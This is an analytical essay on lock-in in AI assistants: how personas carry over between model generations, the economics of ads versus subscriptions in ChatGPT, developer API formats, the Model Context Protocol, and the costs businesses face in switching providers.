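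MacAskill and Davidson mention training data as a source of path dependence. They add that employees may resist changing what they have always done, and that each generation of AI will help to develop the next. They don't estimate how strong any of these effects is.

*Why AI Systems Can't Help Developing Personalities* (Pillay, 2026) reports that several Chinese models were trained partly on Claude's outputs, and that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi 2.5, it answered "I am Claude" to several users who asked who it was. This shows that outputs can carry something from one company's model to another's. But a model can pick up a name without the rest of the persona, and a few users' reports don't show how often this happened.

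Pillay also describes the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which models from different companies work on weekly challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that its computer was full of bugs and tended to give up. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, showed similar paranoia but usually tried to work out what to do about it. Other new versions have clearly departed from the old ones. For example, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.5 less emotive and less positive than other recent Claude models.

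A better measurement would compare two versions of the same new model, one trained with its predecessor's outputs and one without, on identical tests of warmth, deference and refusal. Estimates of how long a persona lasts depend heavily on the result. If each generation keeps half of whatever was distinctive about the one before, only 3% is left after five generations, compared with 59% if each keeps 90%.

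Five generations may not take long. ChatGPT went from GPT-4o to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in about four months, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 was gone from the app by 11 March 2026. With each release, OpenAI can correct the persona, as it did when it made GPT-5.1 warmer by default, but traits that go unnoticed can carry over again. Inheritance is therefore most likely to preserve traits that nobody tests for.

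Companies may find some traits hard to correct. Anthropic has written that human-like behaviour seems to be the default for these models, and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way. Companies could never easily have done otherwise, so this isn't lock-in. A narrower trait, such as a polite, apologetic manner, could still lock in if chatbot prose written that way becomes a large part of the text that models learn from. A company that wants a different manner may then have to do more work each year to get it.

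Changing an assistant's instructions may not change its behaviour in conversations already under way. Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, tested small open models from the Qwen and Yi families in conversations where the model began either by presenting itself as the user's only support or by keeping a boundary. Chen then replaced the opening instructions with generic ones and continued both kinds of conversation with the same neutral messages. The models' behaviour in the two kinds stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale. In related tests, deleting a stretch of the conversation undid its effect, but continuing the conversation without deleting it did not. Someone who talks to an assistant in one very long chat may therefore keep getting the old manner after an update until they start a new chat.

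## Subscriptions, advertising and commissions

A company can rewrite its assistant's instructions in an afternoon, although the change may take a while to reach old conversations. Changing how the assistant earns money is harder because the company has to replace the revenue it gives up.

### Who pays for each assistant

Until recently ChatGPT relied mainly on subscriptions. Egan and colleagues put consumer subscriptions at about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024. That share had fallen to 60% by early 2026. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and the first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February. Adults see ads on the free version and on Go, which costs $8 a month (Goldman, 2026), but not on the more expensive plans.

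According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company labels ads, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what the answers say. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Ads don't appear near subjects such as health or politics. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that a language model works out what the user wants over several messages and then runs an auction among advertisers.

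ChatGPT ads were bringing in $100 million a year after six weeks, according to PPC Land, and $1 billion by the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) gives $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These annualised figures project a recent period over a full year, so a shopping holiday inflates them. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) puts OpenAI's total annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, so ads make up roughly 4% to 6% of it.

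Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in assistants. It said that if it revisited the decision, it would explain why. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues note in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) that Claude remains strictly ad-free. Anthropic can afford this partly because it earns most of its revenue from businesses.

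Google sells Gemini subscriptions and shows ads alongside the AI answers in its search engine. Goldman reports that two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app. That statement leaves Google free to add them later, and The Information has reported that Google had already taken steps to sell ads in its chatbot.

Commissions are the least developed source of income. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a fee, but the following spring it let shops go back to their own checkouts. OpenAI didn't include commissions in its August 2026 list of its main sources of income, so they are presumably still small. At a commission of 2%, a user would have to spend $100 a month through ChatGPT to bring in $2. Commissions could still harm the quality of advice more than ads, which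 appear in a box that the company can remove. A company that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to favour some products in the answer itself, where users may not notice.

### What would replace the money

A company that drops ads loses what they earned from every free user. To break even, it needs some of those users to start paying:

share who must start paying = monthly ad income per free user ÷ monthly income per new subscriber

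If ads earn $2 per free user and a subscription earns $20, one free user in ten would have to subscribe to match the ad revenue. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion free users, so 110 million of them would have to subscribe, roughly doubling the number who pay. The increase would have to be even steeper in the United States, where only 2.9% of consumers pay for any of the four big providers.

Today's ads earn much less than $2. The table attributes all ad income to 1.1 billion free users, although Go subscribers see ads too.

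| Ad income per year | Per free user per month | Must start paying $20 a month | Must start paying $8 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion (before the 2026 holidays) | $0.15 | 0.8%, or 8 million | 1.9%, or 21 million |
| $3 billion (after Cyber Monday) | $0.23 | 1.1%, or 13 million | 2.8%, or 31 million |
| $13 billion | $1 | 5%, or 55 million | 12.5%, or 138 million |
| $26 billion | $2 | 10%, or 110 million | 25%, or 275 million |

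Finding 8 million new subscribers would be difficult but possible, while 110 million is probably unrealistic. Subscribers also tend to use more computing power. If that costs an extra $8 a month each, a $20 plan leaves only $12 to replace ad revenue, and the share of users who must subscribe rises from one in ten to one in six.

Better retention helps the company only if the free users who stay because the ads have gone eventually subscribe. Until they do, they earn it nothing and cost it money. Suppose removing ads keeps an extra 5% of free users, and one in twelve of those ends up paying $20 a month. That comes to about 8 cents a month for each original free user, which would replace more than half of what ads earn now, but only 4% if ads earned $2.

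Removing ads could reduce subscriptions, because OpenAI suggests that people who don't want to see ads upgrade to Plus or Pro. Without ads, it would need to give people another reason to pay, most likely tighter limits on free use. Free users can already turn ads off in return for fewer messages a day. The share of free users who choose this would be a good measure of how much people mind the ads.

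Raising prices wouldn't be easy either. Yumei Dou of the investment firm InAI Capital told Lisa that flat subscriptions are "squeezed from both sides", because similar rivals hold prices down while each customer uses more and more computing.

How soon ads could earn $2 per user depends on how fast the ad business keeps growing. It doubled in the three months before the holidays. From $2 billion, it would take another eleven months at that pace to reach $26 billion, but nearly four years if it doubled once a year. Falling ad prices are a reason to expect slower growth. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. That raises the number of ads a user has to see each month to bring in $2 from 33 to 80. Most campaigns are now billed for clicks or results instead of views, so the number of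 ads needed also depends on how well they work.

### Why removing ads gets harder

OpenAI's spending plans already depend on revenue it has yet to earn. It has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, which, according to The Next Web, are based on its revenue growing from $25 billion to $280 billion by 2030. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports the same target. The Information says OpenAI expects a total of $110 billion from non-paying users through 2030, presumably from shopping as well as ads. The pressure to earn this revenue begins when the company signs the contracts, rather than building gradually as ad revenue arrives.

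OpenAI could still afford to give up the $2 billion a year it makes from ads. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The greater loss would be the ad income it expects later.

Advertisers have arrived within months. By the end of August, OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers and more than 50 technology and measurement partners. Many campaigns relied on code that advertisers install on their own websites to report purchases back. Advertisers could buy ads in 63 countries by 24 September, up from one in April, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*. Having more advertisers makes each ad space more valuable. In a typical ad auction, a lone bidder pays only the minimum price, but when several compete, the winner has to outbid the runner-up. The income that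 a company would have to replace if it dropped ads can therefore grow even if the number of users doesn't.

Still, most advertisers wouldn't lose much if ChatGPT's ads disappeared, because they could move their budgets to Google or Instagram. Some might not mind, since MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that agencies were complaining that the ads weren't performing days before OpenAI announced the billion-dollar milestone. The people who sell the ads have more to lose, since their jobs depend on them. Established advertising industries can also resist change effectively, as Google found when it tried to stop its browser from accepting third-party cookies, which track people across websites.

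Advertising also ties revenue to how much people use the assistant. A subscriber who sends twice as many messages costs more to serve and pays the same, while a free user who does so can see twice as many ads, each worth 2.5 cents at $25 per thousand. Managers then have a reason to set targets for time spent. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it doesn't optimise for time spent, and there is little public evidence either way. A manager can drop such a target within a quarter, but if engineers have spent years adjusting the assistant's manner to meet it, those changes are harder to undo.

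ChatGPT was free for more than three years before it had ads, so ads didn't create the expectation that assistants should be free. But they may raise expectations of the free version. OpenAI says ad income pays for better free models and higher limits, and users who get used to those will notice if either gets worse. If the company removed ads without replacing the income, many people would find the product worse, even without the ads.

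Investors may react faster than users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) describes growing pressure on OpenAI to justify an $852 billion valuation before it sells shares to the public. That valuation is about 17 times its annualised revenue. If investors applied the same multiple to ads, dropping $2 billion of ad income would cut the company's value by $34 billion. The multiple is crude, and investors might apply a higher one to a fast-growing business. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and the pressure will probably increase after that because shareholders will see revenue every quarter.

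Investors don't insist on ads, however. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Investors care about ads at OpenAI because the company has told them to expect the income.

### Do ads drive people away?

On 26 March, six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few people were dismissing the ads. In August it said its measures of trust and overall experience had remained strong. These results are encouraging, but the early test was mild, with ads appearing only about 0.8% of the time, according to PPC Land.

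Six weeks is also too short to measure the full effect of advertising on use. The longest good experiment comes from Pandora, an internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports that nearly 35 million listeners were randomly assigned to different amounts of advertising for 21 months. More ads led people to listen less and made some stop altogether. The long-run effect was three times what a one-month experiment would have found. An audio ad interrupts the music, so it is probably more annoying than an ad in a box under a chatbot's answer, but users could well take a similar time to react.

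Ads inside the answer might provoke even less resistance. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang et al., 2024), 179 people used chatbots, some of which worked product placements into their replies. Participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. OpenAI rules out such placements, and this finding is a good reason to. People won't leave a product over bias they haven't noticed, so competition would do little to discourage hidden ads.

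Zhang and colleagues model what happens in the long run. For each question from a free user, a company decides whether to include an ad. An ad brings in money immediately. An ad-free answer brings in nothing, but it makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company should therefore show an ad only if:

ad income now > future profit lost by showing the ad

Suppose an ad pays 2 cents, while an ad-free answer would raise the user's chance of ever subscribing by one in 10,000. If a subscriber is worth $150 in profit, the ad-free answer is worth 1.5 cents, so the company should show the ad. If a subscriber is worth $300, the ad-free answer is worth 3 cents, so the company should leave the ad out.

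In a simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, Zhang and colleagues found that always showing ads earned more at first but lost users and slowed subscriptions. Never showing ads kept the most users but cost the most early on. The best policy showed ads some of the time. Switching to ad-free answers later didn't recover the gains from offering them from the start. If that is right, each year a company with ads has less to gain from removing them, because the people who minded them most have already left.

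The size of this effect depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that ads reduce retention, so it can't be evidence that they do. It also assumes that an answer with an ad adds nothing to the user's good experience of the assistant, which seems wrong, since a useful answer is still useful with an ad under it. Finally, it assumes that people who leave never come back. Real users can return, so removing ads late should recover more than it does in the simulation.

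### Google's turn to advertising

Google is the obvious precedent because its founders foresaw the problem. Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), while they were graduate students at Stanford. In an appendix, they predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine in academia.

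Google was selling ads by 2000. Like OpenAI now, it labelled them and kept them apart from the results, which seemed to avoid the worst of the problem. It also licensed its search technology to other websites, but that soon became a minor source of revenue. Advertising provided about three quarters of Google's revenue in 2001 and 99% in 2004. Two decades later, it still provided about three quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which by then also sold cloud computing, phones and subscriptions.

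Google therefore had perhaps four years after its first ads to choose another way to pay for search. Brin and Page were in charge the whole time and had written down the reasons to be careful, so leaders' good intentions are evidently not much protection once advertising starts to succeed.

It is harder to say how far their prediction came true. Google has always maintained that advertisers can't buy a better place in its unpaid results. But emails from the US government's antitrust case show that in 2019, when revenue was falling short, ads executives pressed the search team to help increase the number of searches. Ben Gomes, the head of search, objected that the team was becoming too involved with ads. This is the best evidence that advertising targets can influence the product, and it dates from nearly twenty years after Google's first ads.

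The journalist John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success but that the two companies' situations aren't really the same (Battelle (2026), *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*). One difference is that OpenAI already had a large subscription business when it started selling ads, so it has other income to fall back on. Another is that a search in 2000 was cheap to answer, whereas every ChatGPT reply uses expensive computing power. Free users therefore cost OpenAI more, which makes it harder to support them without ads.

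### Companies add ads more often than they drop them

Netflix opposed advertising for years, then introduced a cheaper plan with ads in late 2022. The Information cites Netflix as an example of how long it takes to build an ad business. In 2025, ads brought in about $1.5 billion of Netflix's $45 billion in revenue, a smaller share than OpenAI reached in ten months. Advertising doesn't always become a company's main source of revenue, especially when its customers are used to paying. But Netflix has kept the ads, and Amazon went further in 2024 by showing ads to existing Prime Video customers unless they paid extra.

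Companies that began with ads have added subscriptions. YouTube has sold an ad-free version since 2015, and Meta began offering one for Facebook and Instagram in Europe in 2023, under pressure from regulators. Both still show ads to non-subscribers. A subscription lets the people who most dislike ads pay to avoid them, which probably weakens the pressure to remove ads for everyone else.

Even a long ad-free period can end. WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why they didn't sell ads, and the app charged some users $1 a year instead. It dropped the fee in 2016, two years after Facebook bought it, and began showing ads in 2025. Anthropic could also drop its promise to keep Claude ad-free if its business customers stopped covering the cost of its free users.

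At least one AI company has given up ads. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, introduced them in late 2024 and began phasing them out about a year later. The ads had earned very little, so it had almost no revenue to replace.

### Could ad-free rivals keep the choice open?

The main reason to expect ads to last is that most people won't pay, each free user costs money, and no other source of income is growing as fast. But the card data suggest that customers readily move between assistants, and Claude's success suggests that a company can do well without ads. In Zhang and colleagues' model, ads are also worth showing on fewer questions when rivals are stronger, because users annoyed by ads have better alternatives.

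That last result partly reflects the researchers' assumption about how competition affects the value of ad-free answers. Competition could have the opposite effect. If a user will probably leave within a few months whatever the company does, their future subscription is worth little, and the company has more reason to earn ad revenue now.

The argument from competition is also weaker once paying and free users are considered separately. People who pay $20 a month for ChatGPT don't see ads, so Claude's ad-free plan gives them no extra reason to switch. The people who do see ads are mostly those who won't pay, and an ad-free rival loses money on each of them. If each free user costs 50 cents a month, serving a billion of them costs $6 billion a year. Anthropic can offer a limited free version as a sample, but it has little reason to offer a generous one to a billion people.

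Google could afford to keep the Gemini app free of ads, because it can pay for the app out of its search advertising. As long as it does, people who dislike ads in ChatGPT have a large, capable alternative that costs nothing, so OpenAI has to limit how many it shows. If Gemini adopts ads too, that alternative disappears, and neither company will have much reason to be the first to remove them. Google's decision about ads in Gemini therefore probably matters more than Anthropic's promise to keep them out of Claude.

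Ads in free assistants seem more likely to last than any particular persona or way of storing memories. They haven't locked in yet, because OpenAI could still replace the ad income with a fairly small number of new subscribers. At the growth rates above, that could stop being true in one to four years.

How the ads work is a separate choice, and it is still easy to change. Users can already turn off personalisation, and a regulator could ban companies from using people's past chats to choose ads without banning ads themselves. The separation between ads and answers may be the most important part to protect early. OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. If advertisers come to pay more for ads inside the conversation than for ads in a box beneath it, a company that moves them back out will lose the extra revenue.

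## Developer interfaces, connectors and agents

A company that has built software on OpenAI's models can't leave as easily as an advertiser, who can move the same money from ChatGPT to Google the next day. The company would have to rework its software, which depends on how OpenAI formats requests, stores files and connects agents to other systems. Providers can make leaving easier by agreeing on common standards, but those standards may then become hard to change.

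### What a developer has to redo

Suppose an online furniture shop builds an assistant that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop's software sends each customer's message to a model through an API, together with instructions and a list of tools, which are actions the software can carry out when the model's output calls for them. Changing provider could affect six parts of this system.

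| Part | What it is | What the shop must do to move |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | The layout of each message to the model and each reply | Change a few lines if the new provider accepts the old format, or else rewrite the code that sends and reads messages |
| Tuned prompts | Instructions the shop adjusted until one model followed them well | Test them on the new model and rewrite those that fail |
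| Tool definitions | Descriptions of actions such as looking up an order | Translate them, then check that the new model picks the right tool |
| Stored files and threads | Documents and past conversations on the provider's computers | Export them, if the provider allows it, and upload them again |
| Cached context | Text the provider has already processed and can reuse cheaply | Pay the new provider full price to process it once |
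| Agent permissions | Logins, and limits on what the agent may do | Issue new logins, set the limits again and repeat the security checks |

The request format is often the easiest of these to change, while tuned prompts can take weeks to rework. If the shop tries a new model on 300 past conversations and a person needs four minutes to judge each answer, one round of testing takes 20 hours. The shop has to test again every time it rewrites its prompts.

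Much of this work takes about as long for a light user of the model as for a heavy one. If moving costs $50,000 and would halve the bill, a company that spends $1 million a year on the model recovers the cost in about five weeks, while one that spends $20,000 a year needs five years. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, saving several million dollars.

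### OpenAI's format spreads to its rivals

Many developers wrote their first AI software for OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's rivals had reason to accept requests in the same format. According to Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, developers who use OpenAI's code libraries can switch to Gemini by changing three lines: the access key, the web address and the model name. Google recommends its own interface to developers who don't already use those libraries, so it evidently supports OpenAI's format to win customers over, much as it offers consumers a tool for importing their chats.

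Each rival that accepts the format makes it easier to leave OpenAI, but also gives new developers another reason to use the format. The amount of code that depends on such interfaces is growing quickly. According to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*, more than 1.1 million public projects on the code-sharing site now include a library for calling language models, 178% more than a year earlier.

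OpenAI has since designed a newer format, Responses, and recommends it for new projects. But Google's instructions for calling a recent Gemini model through OpenAI's libraries still use the older one, Chat Completions. So a company can lose control over when people stop using a format it invented.

To spread the newer format, OpenAI launched an open specification based on it in January 2026. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that the specification's supporters include Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and that it aims to let developers change models without rewriting their code. *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, already treats OpenAI's newer format as a de facto standard, comparable to HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. The draft is one contributor's proposal, so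 it isn't evidence that the industry has agreed on the format.

The details of the format probably don't matter much. Open Responses notes that providers had already converged on the same building blocks, such as messages and tool calls, and differed mainly in how they encoded them. If the industry settles on a slightly clumsy encoding, programmers lose a little time. The building blocks could matter more, because they represent work with a model as a conversation. That suits a chatbot but may be a worse fit for an agent that monitors a factory all day.

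### Why incompatibility need not last

Even where providers keep different formats, someone can build a converter. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn called such inventions gateway technologies in a 1988 article on the history of electricity supply. In the 1880s, many cities had local networks that ran on direct current, while alternating current could carry power much further. The rotary converter let distant alternating-current power stations feed these local networks. It also helped alternating current become the general system, because choosing it no longer meant abandoning everything that ran on direct current.

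Software converters are far cheaper than rotating machines. LLM-Rosetta, for example, translates requests between several providers' formats. Translating between five formats would take 20 one-way converters if done directly, but only ten if each format converts to and from a common one.

Converters don't always hide the differences between providers. Mozilla.ai's library gives developers one interface to many providers, but its documentation page *Responses* shows that the type of reply still depends on the provider. A converter also can't make a new model follow the furniture shop's old instructions as well as the previous model did. Converters can remove most of the work of changing request formats and translating tool definitions, but they do little about tuned prompts or permissions.

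### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting assistants to other services raises a similar problem on a larger scale. If five assistants each needed a separate connector to each of 1,000 services, developers would build 5,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each assistant and each service would implement the standard once, for a total of 1,005 implementations.

Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A company that wants assistants to use its service runs an MCP server, a program that lists what the service can do and carries out requests. Any assistant that supports the protocol can then connect to it. After a year, the project reported 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of the libraries for building with MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025). ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol.

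In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded the new body together, with support from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Its board decides on budgets and new projects, but the same maintainers as before kept control of MCP's technical direction. The gift can't explain why rivals adopted MCP, since the biggest had already done so, but it may have reassured them that Anthropic wouldn't later turn the standard to its own advantage.

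The maintainers then showed that they could still change the core of the protocol. Until July 2026, an assistant and a server opened a session, and the server had to keep track of it. A service running on many machines had to send each later request to the machine that held the session, or give all the machines a shared memory. In the new version, every request carries the information needed to answer it, so any machine can respond. Some developers had to rewrite code that relied on sessions. By then the Model Context Protocol (2026) project was counting close to half a billion downloads a month, about five times as many as in December, though downloads don't measure the number of users because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly.

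If 10,000 servers each need one day of work, the total is about 45 years of one engineer's time, though each owner loses only a day. Getting everyone to switch to the new design without breaking connections in the meantime is harder. To address this, the maintainers updated the main libraries and adopted a rule that features they plan to remove must keep working for at least twelve months. The rule protects developers, but it means even an urgent improvement may have to coexist with the old design for a year.

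Replacing MCP would be much harder than revising it. A new protocol would be of little use to services until assistants adopted it, or to assistants until services did, unless a converter let assistants use it to reach existing MCP servers from the first day. MCP is therefore well on its way to feature lock-in as the general method of connecting assistants to services, though its details remain open to change.

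### How developers switch on OpenRouter

The best public data on developers' choices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracks daily use there from January to April 2025. Use of successful new models jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks, but new models didn't always take users from rivals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious drop in the use of other models.

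Fradkin also found that the users of popular apps relied on a mixture of models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, they used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. This is weaker evidence of multihoming than it seems, because people can choose their own model in these apps, and the mixture could look the same if each person always used one model.

Demirer and colleagues followed the marketplace until December 2025, when the ten leading models had about 60% of use. None of the ten had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each ranked first among model makers at some point that year. In their firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still had over 90% of their use on one model. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms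 using several models may have had only one provider.

More recent OpenRouter figures show an even larger shift. Taboga estimates that the share of traffic going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. But traffic to those models nearly tripled over the same six months, while traffic to all other models grew more than fifteenfold, so the shift could have happened without any existing customer leaving.

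OpenRouter is a poor guide to how easily other businesses can switch, and probably makes switching look easier than it is for them. It spares developers from dealing with separate formats and bills, and its customers are disproportionately young companies that make apps.

Even on OpenRouter, developers don't treat all models as interchangeable. Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), separates open models, which other companies can also run, from proprietary ones. When the price of one product rises by 10%, use of a typical product of the same kind rises by about 1.3%, but use of a typical product of the other kind rises by less than 0.1%. Technical obstacles can't explain much of that difference, because switching between the two kinds is about as easy as switching within one. Differences in quality, trust or company rules are more likely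 reasons. These differences may not last, since Lisk's data end in February 2026, before most of the shift that Taboga describes.

### The price of moving a long conversation

A model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an app normally has to send the whole conversation again with each new message. To save work, providers keep a processed copy of the repeated text, called a cache, and charge much less for that text. A new provider has no cache of the conversation, so it charges full price.

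In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. In November, they sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and to an Alibaba Qwen model that hadn't.

| Length of history | Cost at the new provider, compared with the old one's cached price | Cost at the new provider, compared with the old one's price without a cache |
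|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 13 times as much | 47% less |
| 100,000 tokens | 25 times as much | 44% less |
| 200,000 tokens | 26 times as much | 44% less |

The new provider was cheaper than the old one when neither had a cache. A customer who moves loses the savings from the old provider's cache, but those savings are small. Processing the longest history costs around 3 cents at Qwen's listed price of about 11 cents per million tokens. It would cost about $2 at $10 per million, the price Taboga gives for Claude Fable 5.

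The customer pays this once per conversation, since the new provider then builds its own cache. A company that wants to leave can also start new conversations with the new provider and finish the old ones with the old provider. Caching discourages using two providers in the same long conversation more than it discourages leaving, because both providers have to process the history. However, Lu and colleagues tested only two inexpensive models, and the gap between cached and full prices varies by provider.

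### Businesses that buy directly

Large companies often sign contracts directly with providers and seldom replace one with another. Costa's *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a survey in which only 11% of business teams had changed provider in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider. At a steady 11% a year, it would take about six years for half of the teams to change provider at least once.

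Market shares have still shifted a lot. In the same series of surveys, OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Both findings can be true because the market grew so fast. Suppose total spending rose from $100 million to $1 billion. OpenAI's revenue would have grown from $50 million to $270 million and Anthropic's from $12 million to $400 million, which could happen without any customer leaving either company. Once growth slows, providers will have to win more of their business from rivals' existing customers, and any lock-in will be easier to see.

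These surveys come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. A rival survey by a16z, an investor in OpenAI, found that 78% of large companies regularly used OpenAI's models, compared with 44% for Anthropic's. Spending and adoption differ, so both could be right, but each investor's figures favor the company it partly owns. Costa sensibly compares them with other sources. One independent panel of about 1,000 companies put adoption near 85% for OpenAI and 55% for Anthropic, which is closer to a16z's findings. CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026) calls for similar caution because it was written for a technology trade association. It concludes from frequent changes of leader that broad new regulation would be premature.

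Businesses more often add a provider than replace one. In a16z's survey, 81% of large companies were using or testing at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68% the previous year. Costa thinks this will last because different models are good at different jobs. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models. It added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025, after seven models beat its original system on Harvey's own legal tests.

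Some companies also pay to avoid depending on one provider. JPMorgan built an internal portal, now serving more than 200,000 employees, that can use models from different providers. Its data chief said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". The portal is a converter built for a single company, and a small firm may not be able to justify building one. Even a bank needs a new security review and data-handling agreement for each provider it adds.

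The low rate of switching could mean that leaving is expensive, or just that customers are satisfied. One test would be to watch companies that had to rewrite their software anyway. If switching costs had been holding them back, more of them than usual should change provider during the rewrite.

### When the provider forces a move

OpenAI made such a test possible when it shut down its Assistants API on 26 August 2026. The API stored developers' instructions and their customers' conversations on OpenAI's computers, which saved developers work but made them more dependent on the company. OpenAI gave developers a year's notice and told them to move to the Responses API. Developers who used the Assistants API through Microsoft's cloud service also had to rewrite their agents, according to advice on Microsoft's support site.

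According to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the move replaced stored conversations, called threads, with a different sort of object that can also hold tool calls and their results. A forum post titled *Are they deprecating the Assistants API?* records that OpenAI had earlier promised a guide that would let developers preserve all their data. But OpenAI later said it wouldn't provide an automatic tool for moving threads, and since the shutdown developers can no longer retrieve them through the old interface. Anyone who hadn't kept a copy has presumably lost them.

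OpenAI also suggested that developers turn their stored instructions into reusable "prompts", but in June 2026 it announced plans to retire those as well. Developers who followed the advice early may have to move twice. Those who kept instructions and conversations in their own systems and used OpenAI only to run the model had the least to redo.

The Assistants API also shows that a feature can be hard for users to leave without being locked in. Moving off it would have been a lot of work for many developers, but OpenAI could end it because the developers had to do most of that work. A feature is harder to remove when its removal would also hurt the company that controls it, for example because customers would leave.

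Customers can leave a provider unusually easily when it retires an interface, because they have to rewrite their software anyway. Suppose a furniture shop needs three weeks to rewrite its software for OpenAI's new interface, or four weeks to rewrite it for a rival's. Leaving would normally take four weeks more work than staying, but now it takes only one week more. Each forced move gives customers another chance to reconsider, so a provider has some reason to keep even an awkward interface running.

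### Apps and agents inside assistants

A developer who uses an ordinary API gains little from other developers using it, apart from shared code and advice. Apps inside an assistant could create a much stronger network effect, because users and app makers would attract each other. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Claude's directory lists more than 950 MCP servers, which millions of people use every day. Some of these servers can now show buttons, charts and forms inside the conversation.

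MCP spreads much of this network effect across the industry. Suppose an app earns its maker 10 cents a year for each person who uses a particular assistant. A separate version that costs $50,000 to build pays for itself within a year only on assistants with at least 500,000 users. If MCP reduces the extra cost to $2,000, 20,000 users are enough. A small assistant can then offer many of the same apps as ChatGPT, and each new app makes MCP more valuable without tying users to one company.

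That could change if assistants added important features that worked only in their own apps. A company could also use its directory to favour certain apps, or offer better terms to developers who didn't build for its rivals. The share of popular apps that work in only one assistant would be a good early measure of whether this is happening.

Standing access, such as permission for an agent to read a company's email at any time, mainly creates a switching cost. An agent's access to one company's email doesn't become more useful when other companies grant access to theirs. An MCP extension may make switching easier for large organisations by letting an administrator approve a connector once through the company's existing login system, so that employees get access automatically. If 5,000 employees each had to approve ten connectors at one minute per connector, setting up a new assistant would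 take them more than 800 hours in total. If the new assistant also supports the extension, an administrator might be able to set it up in an afternoon.

Agents could still create a strong network effect if businesses admit only the ones they trust. The software company Honeycomb told the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project that agents already make nearly 20% of the monthly interactive queries on its service. An airline or bank with that much traffic from agents will want to know which ones it can safely let in. If checking each company's agent costs $20,000 a year, the airline or bank may approve the three or four most popular and block the rest. Users would then have a good reason to choose a big provider, even with MCP open to everyone.

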